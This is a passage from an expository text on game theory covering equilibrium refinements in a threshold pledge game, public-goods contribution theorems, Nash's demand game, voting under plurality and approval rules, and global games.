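| **7** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The five splits along the diagonal are strict equilibria. A player who raises her pledge pays more for the same project, and one who lowers it loses the project and with it a gain of at least 1. Strict equilibria survive every deletion, and every remaining pledge is part of one of these five, so the process stops here. The order of deletion doesn't change the result, because pledges from 3 to 7 can never be deleted. This means 7 is always available to dominate the pledges above it, and once those are deleted, 3 dominates the pledges below it.

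Because a stable set must contain a stable set of the smaller game, no stable set can consist only of equilibria in which failure is certain. Reaching this conclusion takes two rounds of deleting weakly dominated pledges. Strict dominance alone deletes only the pledge of 10. Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure allows one round of weak dominance and then only strict dominance. It stops after the first round because every pledge from 0 to 7 gives the same payoff against an opponent who pledges 0.

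The nine failures are also perfect equilibria, since they use only pledges that are undominated in the original game. But the trembles that support them are strange. If both players mean to pledge 0, then 0 does better than 3 only if more than five-eighths of the opponent's accidental pledges of 7 or more are pledges of 10, the costliest mistake possible. Myerson's proper equilibrium rules out such trembles, because it makes 7 a far more likely mistake than 8, 9 or 10.

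### Equilibria in which the project sometimes fails

Suppose each player pledges 4 or 6 with equal probability. A pledge of 4 earns 4 if the other player pledges 6 and nothing otherwise, so it earns 2 on average, the same as a pledge of 6, which always succeeds. No other pledge earns more than 1.5 on average, so this is an equilibrium. A quarter of the time both players pledge 4 and the project fails. Another quarter of the time both pledge 6, and the collector keeps 2.

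Deleting dominated pledges cannot remove this equilibrium, because it uses only pledges that survive. Trembles cannot remove it either, because it is regular and therefore a stable set by itself, for the reason given for mixed equilibria in coordination games.

Each set of two or more of the five splits has exactly one equilibrium in which each player mixes over her pledges in those splits. This gives 26 mixed equilibria in addition to the five strict ones, and all 31 are stable. Some are much worse than the one with 4 and 6. If each player pledges 3 with probability 4/5 and 7 with probability 1/5, the project fails 64 percent of the time.

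After the two rounds of deletion, each player can count on the other to pledge at least 3. She can therefore secure a payoff of 1 by pledging 7, so failure can no longer be certain in equilibrium. It can still be likely, and dominance does not determine who should pay 3 and who should pay 7.

### Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem

A public good is one that people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Economists usually expect voluntary contributions to pay for too little of such a good, because each person would rather let the others pay. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) proved that a simple contribution game with refunds can avoid this problem.

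Any number of people may take part, and each may contribute any amount up to her wealth. The theorem describes the equilibrium outcomes in terms of the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by withdrawing and using only its own money. If the good is worth more to the group than it costs, the core consists of every way of paying exactly its cost in which nobody pays more than the good is worth to her. If it is worth less, the core contains only the outcome in which nobody pays and the good is not provided.

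Bagnoli and Lipman's refinement, undominated perfect equilibrium, is a perfect equilibrium of the game that remains after deleting all weakly dominated strategies, so players can't make dominated contributions even by mistake. They prove that the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the core.

A second round of deletion would have the same effect as perfection with two players, but not with three. Suppose a third person also values the project at 8. After the first round, a pledge of 0 is still the best reply when the other two pledge 5 each, so nothing more can be deleted, and everyone pledging 0 remains an equilibrium. Trembles remove this equilibrium. If everyone intends to pledge 0, a pledge of 0 pays off only if both opponents make large mistakes at once, while a pledge of 5 pays off if just one of them accidentally pledges 5 or more. When mistakes are rare, one such mistake is far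 more likely than two at once.

The theorem includes the splits (2, 8) and (8, 2), although deletion removed them above, because Bagnoli and Lipman approximate continuous contributions by finer and finer units and count the limits of equilibria as equilibria. If contributions were in cents, the most unequal splits to survive would be (2.01, 7.99) and (7.99, 2.01). As the unit shrinks, these approach (2, 8) and (8, 2).

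The argument depends on the refund. Without it, a player who pledges anything short of the full cost while the other pledges 0 loses her money, and one who pledges 10 loses 2. Both pledging 0 is then a strict equilibrium, so no dominance argument can rule it out. The theorem still holds if the collector returns the excess, provided that contributing an extra dollar never increases what a person gets back by more than a dollar.

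Another option is to pay people who pledge to a project that fails. In the scheme described in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016), they get their money back and share a bonus *B* in proportion to their pledges. If *B* is no larger than the group's total gain from the project, every pure equilibrium raises exactly the cost, and nobody pledges more than a fraction cost/(cost + *B*) of what the project is worth to her. With a bonus of 2 in the pledge game, that limit is about 6.67, which leaves (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4). We don't need a dominance argument to rule out certain failure, because a player could collect the bonus by pledging a little.

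The bonus does not eliminate mixed equilibria, however. In one such equilibrium with *B* = 2, each player pledges 4 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3. The project then fails 4/9 of the time, more often than in the corresponding equilibrium without a bonus.

Bagnoli and Lipman's argument is likewise about pure strategies, and their refinement does not exclude the equilibrium with pledges of 4 and 6. Their theorem also does not determine which point in the core the players will reach. They assume that everyone knows the cost and what the good is worth to everyone else. They expect small departures from this assumption to matter little, but with more uncertainty people may pledge less and accept a greater risk of failure.

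It also helps that, with a single project, anyone who contributes slightly less than her share loses the whole thing. This is no longer true if the group can buy several units. In one of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, two people each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so they should buy both. But someone must then pay more than 1, and by cutting her contribution by 1 she would lose only the second light, worth 0.7 to her. The one-shot game therefore has no pure equilibrium in which they buy both lights.

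Bagnoli and Lipman restore efficiency by collecting for one light at a time, but they need a stronger refinement. It repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies, then requires an equilibrium to be robust to every pattern of trembles over the remaining strategies.

### The Nash demand game

The pledge game can also be read as a bargaining problem. A player who pledges *a* in effect demands 8 − *a* from the joint gain of 6, and the project goes ahead if the two demands total at most 6. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) uses this demand game to study negotiation. Two players announce demands at the same time, and each gets what they asked for if both demands can be met. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every exact division is an equilibrium, because a player who asks for less gets less and a player who asks for more gets nothing. Both players demanding everything is also an equilibrium.

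Nash proposed to reduce this multiplicity by "smoothing" the payoffs. Demands that exceed the available amount succeed with a probability that falls rapidly towards zero as the excess grows, instead of failing for certain. He then finds the equilibria of the smoothed game and lets the amount of smoothing shrink.

Suppose, for example, that the players demand $d_1$ and $d_2$, with total $s=d_1+d_2$, and that a total above 6 succeeds with probability $e^{-(s-6)^2/\varepsilon}$. Player *i* chooses $d_i$ to maximize her demand times this probability, which requires

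$$2d_i(s-6)=\varepsilon.$$

The condition has the same form for both players, so their demands must be equal:

$$d_1=d_2=\frac{3+\sqrt{9+\varepsilon}}{2}.$$

With *ε* = 0.1, each player demands about 3.008. As *ε* shrinks, the demands approach 3, which corresponds to a pledge of 5 from each player. An unequal split cannot last, because the player with the smaller share has less to lose from a breakdown and is more willing to raise their demand.

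In general, this kind of smoothing leads to the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the players' gains. Here the product is 9 for (5, 5), 8 for (4, 6) and 5 for (3, 7). *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) reports van Damme's proof that this solution is the only equilibrium that survives every smoothing in a class modelled on Nash's.

Smoothing can eliminate strict equilibria, which neither deletion nor trembles can do, but only if the players can adjust their demands by amounts comparable to the noise. In the whole-number game with *ε* = 0.1, a player who demands one unit too much has only about a 0.00005 probability of success, so all five strict equilibria survive.

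Even with continuous demands, the answer depends on the shape of the smoothing. Suppose the probability of success falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the total rises from 6 to 6 + *ε*. A player who asks for a small amount *x* more lowers the probability of success by *x*/*ε*, so she expects to lose more than she gains whenever her share exceeds *ε*. Almost every division therefore remains an equilibrium. *Nash's demand game and resource-allocation* reaches a similar conclusion for a variety of economically plausible perturbations.

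Duman and Trockel object to the symmetry in Nash's method. They let the probability of success fall faster for one player than for the other, and find that every efficient division in which both players gain is the unique limit for some degree of asymmetry. For instance, if player 2's probability is the square of player 1's, the smoothed equilibrium approaches a division that gives 4 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. On this view, smoothing returns an equal split because it treats the players equally. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already doubted the method in the 1950s, writing of Nash's argument that "we fail to see why it is relevant".

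*Reasonable Nash demand games* shows that changing the rules cannot make iterated weak dominance produce an equal division if the new rules meet certain conditions of reasonableness that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor introduced in 1994.

### Experiments with thresholds

Real groups fail to fund the good more often than Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem suggests. *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2016) reports that groups in experiments typically pay for it only 40 to 60 percent of the time, even when the subjects have experience.

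Other results have been more encouraging. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992) report in *Voluntary provision of public goods* that in an earlier experiment with a single unit, all seven groups of five provided it. They also mention a political party in Manitoba that asked its larger donors for 250,000 dollars in 1985 and promised refunds if it missed the target. It raised 251,300 dollars.

Their own experiment tested the version with several units. Groups of five could buy up to four units, one after another, at 50 tokens each. The units were worth 100, 90, 80 and 50 tokens to the group as a whole, so it was efficient to buy at least three. In the sessions that reshuffled the groups after every round, groups bought three units in 38 of 79 cases, or 48 percent. In seven more cases, contributions for the third unit fell short by about one token or less.

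As the experimenters had predicted, the subjects did not contribute more than a unit was worth to them, but they struggled to coordinate their contributions. These averaged 55.1 tokens for the first unit, but the total for a unit was exactly 50 in only 5 of 237 observations. In one group that stayed together, a member gave a very large amount for the first unit and then nothing for the second. The others never adjusted, and after the third round the group bought a second unit only once. Bagnoli and colleagues concluded that the stronger refinement did not describe people's behavior.

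Proposing an equal split helps groups coordinate surprisingly little, even though it seems an obvious solution. Alberti and Cartwright describe a 2001 experiment by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks in which the experimenters recommended an equal split. The recommendation had no effect on groups whose members were in identical positions, and it raised the success rate of groups with unequal members only from 48 to 57 percent.

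Alberti and Cartwright explain this with an idea from the economist Robert Sugden, who asked when a recommendation is collectively rational. In their version, a recommendation is collectively rational only if anyone who departs from it makes everyone worse off. The equal split fails this test in the pledge game because if player 1 pledges 6 instead of 5, she loses 1 and player 2 loses nothing.

One experiment tested a rule under which each member proposes a contribution for every member, and the group gets the good only if all the proposals are identical. Any departure from a common proposal then hurts everyone, and the equal split is the only collectively rational recommendation. Once they had gained some experience, groups under this rule succeeded more often than groups without it. Letting members make proposals without requiring agreement made no difference.

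In the pledge game, this rule would increase the number of strict equilibria from 5 to 15, because even an agreement to pledge 7 each would be strict. The problem would be harder by the standards of dominance and stability. People nevertheless coordinate better under this rule, which suggests that their difficulty depends less on how many equilibria survive than on whether one stands out.

Other changes to the rules have had mixed effects. In a two-player experiment with an uncertain threshold, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) let players acquire private information about it, which raised the rate of provision by 12 percentage points. Letting each player see whether the other had acquired information raised it by another 11, mainly when both had done so. Refunds are very important in the theory, but they made only a small difference in *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon 2025), where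 almost all groups reached the threshold with or without them. But contributions in that game brought a return even when the total fell short of the threshold, so players lost less from a failed attempt than they would in the pledge game without refunds.

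## Voting under plurality rule

In the pledge game, changing a single pledge could decide whether the project went ahead, but a single vote rarely changes the result of an election, so voters are often indifferent between ballots. These ties give elections many Nash equilibria. They also make it possible to eliminate strategies by weak dominance, which can't be done in games with generic payoffs.

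Under plurality rule, each voter votes for one candidate, the candidate with the most votes wins, and a fair draw breaks ties. Suppose there are at least three voters and they all vote for z, the candidate they all like least. No voter can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Every other candidate also wins in an equilibrium where everyone votes for that candidate.

Admissibility rules out this equilibrium, because voting for one's favourite weakly dominates voting for one's worst candidate. But *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?* (Dhillon and Lockwood, 1999) shows that with more than three voters admissibility excludes no other vote, because a vote for any other candidate is sometimes the only best reply. Suppose that one of four voters prefers x to y and y to z, and that the others cast one vote for y and two for z. She can keep z from winning outright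 only by voting for y, which produces a tie.

Dhillon and Lockwood give an example with six voters in which each of the three candidates wins in some admissible equilibrium:

| Voters | Ranking, best first | Votes if x wins | Votes if y wins | Votes if z wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | x, y, z | x | y | x |
| **3 and 4** | y, z, x | y | y | z |
| **5 and 6** | z, x, y | x | z | z |

In each case, the winner gets four votes and the runner-up gets two. No voter votes for her worst candidate. A voter who switches alone either changes nothing or creates a tie with a candidate she likes less than the winner.

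A Condorcet winner would beat every rival in a two-way majority vote, and a Condorcet loser would lose to every rival. The example has neither, since x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by four votes to two. De Sinopoli (2000), in *Sophisticated voting and equilibrium refinements under plurality rule*, found that even Selten's perfect equilibrium can exclude at most one candidate, whatever the voters' preferences. With more than three voters, that candidate must be a Condorcet loser. Any other candidate at least ties with some rival in a two-way vote. If everyone votes for whichever of those two she prefers, that candidate wins or ties, and nobody votes for the candidate she likes least.

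### Agreement on the worst candidate

Once voters know that none of them will vote for the candidate he or she likes least, they may be able to rule out further votes. In *Theory of Voting* (1969), Robin Farquharson called this process sophisticated voting. It is iterated weak dominance, with all dominated votes deleted in each round.

Dhillon and Lockwood ask when iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies leads to a single outcome. They assume that no voter is indifferent between two different sets of winners, where a set with several members represents a tie. So if a voter is indifferent between two ballots, given how the others vote, both ballots must produce the same set of winners, and every other voter is indifferent too. This satisfies Marx and Swinkels's condition, so the order of deletion doesn't matter.

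With three candidates, the game is dominance-solvable if more than two-thirds of the voters agree that one candidate, c, is the worst. After the first round of deletion, fewer than a third of the votes can go to c. More than two-thirds go to the other two candidates, a and b, so at least one of them gets more than a third, and c cannot tie for first place. A vote for c is wasted, so each voter does best to vote for whichever of a and b she prefers.

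If agreement is sufficiently below two-thirds, deletion stops after the first round, because every remaining vote is the only best reply to some combination of the others' remaining votes. For an odd number *n* of voters, with at least five, Dhillon and Lockwood prove that this happens whenever the share in agreement is at most

$$1-\frac{\lceil (n+1)/3\rceil+1}{n},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The bound is 4/9 for nine voters and 64/99 for ninety-nine, and it approaches 2/3 as the electorate grows.

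With *K* candidates, more than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the voters must agree on the worst one, and the corresponding condition must hold again after each candidate drops out. In one of Dhillon and Lockwood's examples, five voters rank four candidates as follows:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| **1** | W, Y, X, Z |
| **2 and 4** | X, W, Y, Z |
| **3** | W, X, Y, Z |
| **5** | Z, W, X, Y |

Four of the five voters, more than three-quarters, rank Z last, so Z drops out. Four of the five, more than two-thirds, then rank Y last among the remaining three, so Y drops out too. W then beats X by three votes to two. If everyone had voted for her favourite, W and X would have tied with two votes each.

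Such agreement would be rare if preferences were random. If each voter is independently and equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three candidates, Dhillon and Lockwood's sufficient condition holds about 6 percent of the time with ten voters and 0.3 percent with twenty. They regard these figures as lower bounds because social forces tend to make voters' preferences correlated.

### Nine voters

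Suppose seven of nine voters rank c last. In the first round of elimination, these seven rule out voting for c, which can then get at most two votes. Their votes go to a and b, so one of those two gets at least four and c cannot win. In the second round, everyone votes for whichever of a and b she prefers, and the majority's choice wins.

If only six voters rank c last, c can get three votes, and there is a three-way tie if the other six voters divide equally between a and b. But suppose one of the remaining three voters ranks the candidates a, c, b. Her vote for c can matter only by completing that tie, and if she votes for a instead, a wins outright. She therefore rules out voting for c, which leaves c with at most two votes, and the argument continues as before.

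Dhillon and Lockwood's result leaves open the case in which all three remaining voters rank c first. The answer then depends on the strength of the voters' preferences. If one of the three prefers her second choice for certain to an equal chance of all three candidates, she also stops voting for c, and c can no longer win. If none of them does, but all six voters who rank c last prefer their own second choices for certain to the equal chance, nothing more can be deleted after the first round.

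A third possibility is that deletion leads to a single but poor outcome. Suppose each voter values her favourite candidate at 3, her second choice at 1 and her last choice at 0. An equal chance of each candidate winning is then worth 4/3 to her.

| Voters | Ranking, best first | Votes left after round 1 | Vote left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three** | a, b, c | a or b | a |
| **Three** | b, a, c | a or b | b |
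| **Three** | c, a, b | c or a | c |

For a voter in the first group, voting for a weakly dominates voting for b. Voting for b to stop c could help only if the others cast two votes for a, three for b and three for c. Even then, voting for b would give her 1, while voting for a would produce a three-way tie, worth 4/3. By the same reasoning, the second group votes for b.

This leaves c's supporters. If one of them votes for a, a wins, which is worth 1 to her. If she votes for c, the result is a three-way tie when the other two also vote for c, and a wins otherwise. Voting for c is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so all three vote for c and the election ends in a three-way tie. Yet a is the Condorcet winner and would beat each rival by six votes to three, while c would lose to each by the same margin.

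### When deletion elects the Condorcet winner

If more than two-thirds of the voters rank c last, both a and b would beat c in a two-way vote. The winner between a and b is then a Condorcet winner, and deletion elects that candidate. If a and b tie, both count as Condorcet winners. Dhillon and Lockwood also prove that with three candidates and at least four voters, a dominance-solvable game always has a Condorcet winner, but many elections with a Condorcet winner are not dominance-solvable.

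With three voters, even the first of these statements can fail. If the voters rank the candidates x, z, y; y, x, z; and z, y, x, there is no Condorcet winner. But if each voter would rather have all three candidates equally likely to win than have her second choice win for certain, voting for her second choice is weakly dominated. Everyone then votes for her favourite, and the result is a three-way tie.

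Dhillon and Lockwood conjectured in 1999 that with four or more voters, the solution of a dominance-solvable game is always a Condorcet winner. The tie among nine voters is a counterexample. The tie persists if each group grows by the same factor, which fits De Sinopoli's finding that sophisticated voting can fail to elect the Condorcet winner "even with a large number of voters". Sophisticated voting can also violate Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality rule to produce two-party contests. Dhillon and Lockwood's result for large electorates excludes such cases by assuming that the share in agreement is not exactly two-thirds.

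De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005), in *Approval Voting*, study the same preferences with two voters in each group under approval voting, which lets each voter vote for as many candidates as she likes. Iterated deletion again leads each voter to vote only for her favourite, and the Condorcet winner and loser are equally likely to win.

### Above the fray

Approval voting does much better than plurality in an election that De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta (2015) describe in *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games*. Everyone ranks a first. Half the voters rank b second, and the other half rank c second. Following Myerson, De Sinopoli and colleagues describe a as "above the fray". With four voters and payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, the election looks like this:

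| Voters | Payoffs from a, b and c | Votes in the bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 3, 2, 0 | b |
| **3 and 4** | 3, 0, 2 | c |

In the bad equilibrium, b and c tie with two votes each, and everyone gets 1 on average. If voter 1 switches to a, the count becomes one vote for a, one for b and two for c, so c wins and she gets 0. She also gets 0 if she switches to c. Every other voter would also get 0 by switching, so the equilibrium is strict. It therefore survives every deletion and is a stable set by itself, although a never wins.

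This resembles the 3/1 coordination game. All four voters would be better off if they all voted for a, but a voter who does so alone takes a vote from the candidate she was supporting to keep out her worst one. Electing a is also a stable outcome. If everyone intends to vote for a and the others occasionally make mistakes, voting for a is still best, because two of the others are far more likely to make mistakes than all three. This equilibrium is not strict, however, because no single voter can change the result when all four vote for a.

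Myerson called an equilibrium discriminatory if voters disregard some candidate as not a serious contender, and he found that plurality rule tends to produce too many such equilibria. De Sinopoli and colleagues also cite Myerson and Robert Weber's argument that more equilibria give political leaders more scope to influence an election by making one of them focal.

Under approval voting, a wins after one round of deleting dominated strategies. An admissible ballot always includes the voter's favourite and never includes her worst candidate, so a gets four votes, while b and c get at most two each. Voting for a no longer prevents a voter from also voting for b or c, so voters have no reason to abandon a for fear that others will.

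### From a single outcome to a unique stable outcome

A stable set could contain equilibria with different election results, in which case stability would not determine the result. Harsanyi's theorem on generic games does not rule this out, because it requires that payoffs can vary independently across all combinations of votes. With four voters and three candidates, there are 81 combinations, but each voter's payoffs depend on only three numbers, her values for the three candidates.

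De Sinopoli proved in 2001 that a plurality game has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes for generic values of the candidates. An outcome here is each candidate's probability of winning. De Sinopoli and colleagues combine this result with existence, connectedness and iterated dominance, three of the 1986 requirements that Mertens-stable sets meet.

As in generic game trees, all the equilibria in a connected set then have the same outcome. Mertens-stable sets are connected, so this applies to each of them. If some order of deletion leads to a single outcome, every Mertens-stable set must contain an equilibrium with that outcome, so all its equilibria have it. That outcome is therefore the game's only Mertens-stable outcome.

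For generic preferences, if seven of nine voters agree on the worst candidate, electing the Condorcet winner is the only stable outcome. Showing this doesn't require checking trembles or calculating the stable set. De Sinopoli and colleagues prove a corresponding result for approval voting, provided that at most three candidates can win in the outcome reached by deleting dominated strategies. They leave open whether it holds when more than three can win.

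Proper equilibrium offers no such guarantee. De Sinopoli found that sophisticated voting can rule out outcomes of proper equilibria under plurality rule.

In *Further remarks on strategic stability in plurality games*, De Sinopoli (1999) showed that for generic preferences, every equilibrium in which two or more candidates might win is regular, and so is a stable set by itself. Stability can therefore exclude an equilibrium only if its winner is certain. In such an equilibrium, some voters may have no influence on the result, and so may be casting votes they could not justify if they had any. But in the bad equilibrium of the four-voter election, every voter can influence the result.

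### When voting is costly

These results assume that voting costs nothing. If voting has even a small cost, a voter who cannot affect the result does better by staying home. The equilibrium in which everyone votes for the worst candidate then disappears without any refinement.

De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2005), in *On the generic strategic stability of Nash equilibria if voting is costly*, prove that generic plurality games with positive voting costs have finitely many equilibria, all regular. Each equilibrium is stable by itself, so strategic stability does not rule out any of them. When voting is free, two ballots that leave the result unchanged tie as best replies. A voting cost makes abstaining better than either ballot, although the two still tie with each other.

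Voting costs do not solve the coordination problem, however. Suppose each voter in the four-voter election pays 0.5 to vote. In the tie between b and c, everyone gets an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A voter who stays home lets her worst candidate win and gets 0, so this is still a strict equilibrium. In another strict equilibrium, one voter votes for a and the other three abstain. If the lone voter abstained too, all three candidates would tie and she would get 5/3 on average, compared with 2.5 if she votes.

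In *On Asymmetric Behaviors if Voting is Costly* (2005), De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni add that in any pure equilibrium, two people who rank the candidates alike and both vote will choose the same candidate. This need not hold when some voters randomize. In one example with nine voters, two people with identical preferences vote for different candidates with certainty, while three others randomize between voting and abstaining.

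### Elections in which plurality does better

Approval voting lets voters support a universal favourite without giving up their influence over the other candidates. But it can also lead to worse results than plurality. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier give an example with three voters and four candidates:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | 1000 | 867 | 866 | 0 |
| **Voter 2** | 115 | 1000 | 0 | 35 |
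| **Voter 3** | 0 | 35 | 115 | 1000 |

Here b is the Condorcet winner and c the Condorcet loser. Under plurality, voter 2 can affect the result only if the other two vote for different candidates. If neither votes for b, her vote for b creates a three-way tie, which gives her at least 333, while any other vote gives her at most 115. If one of them votes for b, her vote for b makes b win. Voting for b therefore weakly dominates her other votes. By the same reasoning, voter 3 votes for d. Voter 1 then votes for b, who wins, because this gives her 867, while voting for a would create a three-way tie worth about 622 to her.

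The approval game has a stable equilibrium in which voter 1 approves a and c but not b, although she prefers b to c. Voter 2 always approves b and adds a with probability 3/4. Voter 3 always approves d and adds c with probability 3/4. The Condorcet winner b wins with probability 1/64, while a and c each win with probability 31/64. Voter 1 gets about 917.4 from approving a and c, and about 917.0 from approving a alone. The margin is small, but the equilibrium is regular, so every game with slightly different payoffs has a similar equilibrium.

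This example alone does not show that approval must do worse, because the approval game might also have better equilibria. *Counterexamples on the Superiority of Approval vs Plurality* (De Sinopoli, 2014) gives a stronger example with three candidates. The Condorcet winner is certain to win in one stable set of the plurality game, but has no chance of winning in any stable set of the approval game. A version with four candidates has the same properties for generic payoffs.

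Negative plurality can also produce bad outcomes. Each voter casts one vote against a candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins. This rule elects a in the four-voter election, since nobody has reason to vote against a. But De Sinopoli and colleagues describe a five-voter election in which it is certain to elect the Condorcet loser. Two voters have payoffs of 3, 0 and 1 from a, b and c, two have payoffs of 0, 3 and 1, and the fifth has payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. Iterated deletion leaves two votes against a, two against b and one against c, so c wins, although a majority prefers a to c and a majority prefers b to c.

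### Dominance under other rules

Other work uses iterated dominance to compare voting rules. Buenrostro and Dhillon (2003), in *Scoring Rule Voting Games and Dominance Solvability*, consider rules under which a voter gives one point to one of three candidates, *s* points to another and none to the last. Plurality has *s* = 0. For *s* below 1/2, they prove that the game is dominance-solvable, and elects a Condorcet winner, if the share of voters who agree on the worst candidate is above

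$$\frac{2-s}{3(1-s)}.$$

The argument is the same as for plurality. A candidate cannot win with less than a third of the points. After the first deletion, candidate c can get at most *s* points from each voter who ranks c last and one point from each of the others. The formula gives the share of voters ranking c last at which this maximum equals a third of all the points. This share is 2/3 for plurality and 7/9 when *s* is 1/4. It reaches 1 when *s* is 1/2, as in the Borda rule, so even unanimous agreement is not always enough there.

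*Dominance solvable approval voting games* (2017) shows that if at most two candidates could win when nobody casts a weakly dominated ballot, an approval voting game is dominance-solvable and its outcome is the Condorcet winner. The four-voter election meets this condition because only candidate *a* could win.

In *Characterising scoring rules by their solution in iteratively undominated strategies*, Basteck (2022) starts from the results one would want a voting rule to produce. Suppose there are three candidates, and every voter prefers the first to the second. It seems reasonable to ignore the second and elect whichever of the other two a majority prefers. Basteck finds that, within a broad class of scoring rules, only approval voting always does this when voters use iterated dominance. But under approval voting, a winning candidate can lose the election after becoming more popular. Basteck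 also proves that no scoring rule with a finite set of ballots always elects the Condorcet winner.

Evidence on how people vote supports strategic voting more than it supports the full deletion argument. Dhillon and Lockwood cite evidence from Britain and Germany that supporters desert candidates who seem to be running third, which is consistent with a belief that such votes are wasted. But Felsenthal, Rapoport and Maoz (1988), in *Tacit co-operation in three-alternative non-cooperative voting games*, tested Farquharson's model in the laboratory and found it inadequate, even though it was designed for voters who know each other's preferences and cannot communicate. Buenrostro and Dhillon cite experiments on other games in which subjects rarely chose dominated strategies but usually stopped after one to three rounds of reasoning. The deletion argument needs only two rounds when seven of nine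 voters agree.

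## Coordination when payoffs are observed with noise

A strict equilibrium survives every deletion in its own game, so ruling one out requires changing the game. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found that a very small change is enough. In a global game, each player gets a slightly different estimate of the payoffs. Iterated strict dominance can then lead to a single equilibrium, although it removes nothing from a coordination game with known payoffs.

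Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the idea with an example from Carlsson and van Damme. Two players decide whether to invest, and the return depends on a number θ, the state of the economy:

| | Invest | Don't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Don't invest** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Investing is strictly dominant if θ is above 1, and not investing is strictly dominant if θ is below 0. If both players know that θ is 0.4, for example, each gets 0.4 if both invest, while a player who invests alone loses 0.6. Both investing and neither investing are then strict equilibria. The same is true for every known θ between 0 and 1.

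A player should invest if she thinks the other will do so with probability above 1 − θ. In the 3/1 coordination game, the corresponding threshold is 1/4, so that game has the same best replies as the investment game with θ = 3/4.

### Deleting from both ends

Now suppose that θ is drawn uniformly from a range that runs from well below 0 to well above 1. Each player sees a private signal equal to θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A strategy now specifies an action for each signal. For a player who sees *x*, the expected value of θ is *x*, and the other player's signal is normally distributed around *x* with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$.

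A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing even if the other player invests, so strict dominance rules out investing there. A player with a signal of 0.05 would invest if she were sure that the other player would too. But when σ = 0.1, the other player's signal is below 0 with probability 0.36, and in that case he won't invest. Her expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31.

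In general, if earlier rounds have ruled out investing at signals below *k*, the most that a player with signal *x* can expect from investing is

$$x-\Phi\!\left(\frac{k-x}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next round rules out investing at every signal that makes this negative. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where investing becomes dominant. With σ = 0.1, the bounds move as follows:

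| Round | Don't invest below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.530 |

Each bound converges to a signal *c* at which a player is indifferent if the other player also switches at *c*. A player who sees exactly *c* thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so she expects *c* − 1/2 from investing. This is zero only when *c* = 1/2, so both limits are 1/2. The only strategy left is to invest when the signal is above 1/2 and not to invest when it is below, with either choice allowed at 1/2.

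The cutoff does not depend on σ, but with less noise the players need more rounds of reasoning about each other. With σ = 0.01, for example, the second round rules out investing only for signals up to 0.027.

Because signals vary continuously, this game has infinitely many strategies, and in infinite games the order in which strictly dominated strategies are deleted can affect the result. Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, define a deletion procedure whose result never depends on the order. It allows a strategy to be deleted even if the strategy that dominates it has already been deleted, and it continues for as many rounds as necessary.

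Even a tiny error has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose σ is 0.01 and both players see 0.9. Each is practically certain that θ is above 0. Each is also at least 90 percent sure that the other is at least 90 percent sure of this, and so on, but this stops being true after 49 levels. Morris and Shin show that the same eventually happens for any probability above one half, however precise the signals are. Each player has to consider what the other would do at a slightly lower signal, and this links her choice to much lower signals, at which investing is dominated.

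### The theorem and its limits

The cutoff agrees with risk dominance. A player who deviates alone loses θ if both were investing and 1 − θ if neither was, so the product of the losses is larger for investing exactly when θ is above 1/2. Carlsson and van Damme proved that this holds for two-player games with two actions each, whether or not the players' payoffs are symmetric. Yildiz, in *Global Games*, a set of lecture notes, gives these assumptions:

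- Payoffs are smooth functions of a state, which may have several dimensions, and their derivatives are bounded.
- The prior distribution of the state has a density that is positive everywhere, bounded and continuously differentiable.
- Each player observes the state plus *ε* times an error. The errors are bounded, independent of the state, and have a continuous density.

Suppose a continuous path leads from state *x* to a state where action A is strictly dominant. Suppose also that, all along the path, both players choosing A is a strict equilibrium, and that this equilibrium risk-dominates the other matching equilibrium wherever the other is also strict. Then, if *ε* is small enough, A is the only action that survives iterated strict dominance for a player who observes *x*.

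If the players were certain that θ lay between 0.2 and 0.8, neither action would be dominant at any signal, and the deletion of dominated strategies could not start. But the extreme states, where one action is dominant, can be very unlikely, as long as they are possible.

As the noise vanishes, players fail to invest when θ is between 0 and 1/2, although both would gain by investing together. Van Damme finds the same in a version of Aumann's stag hunt, in which each player gets 4 if both choose the risky action and *x* if both choose the safe one. If the players observe *x* with noise, they play safe whenever *x* is above 3/2, so at the original value of 2 they give up the outcome that pays 4.

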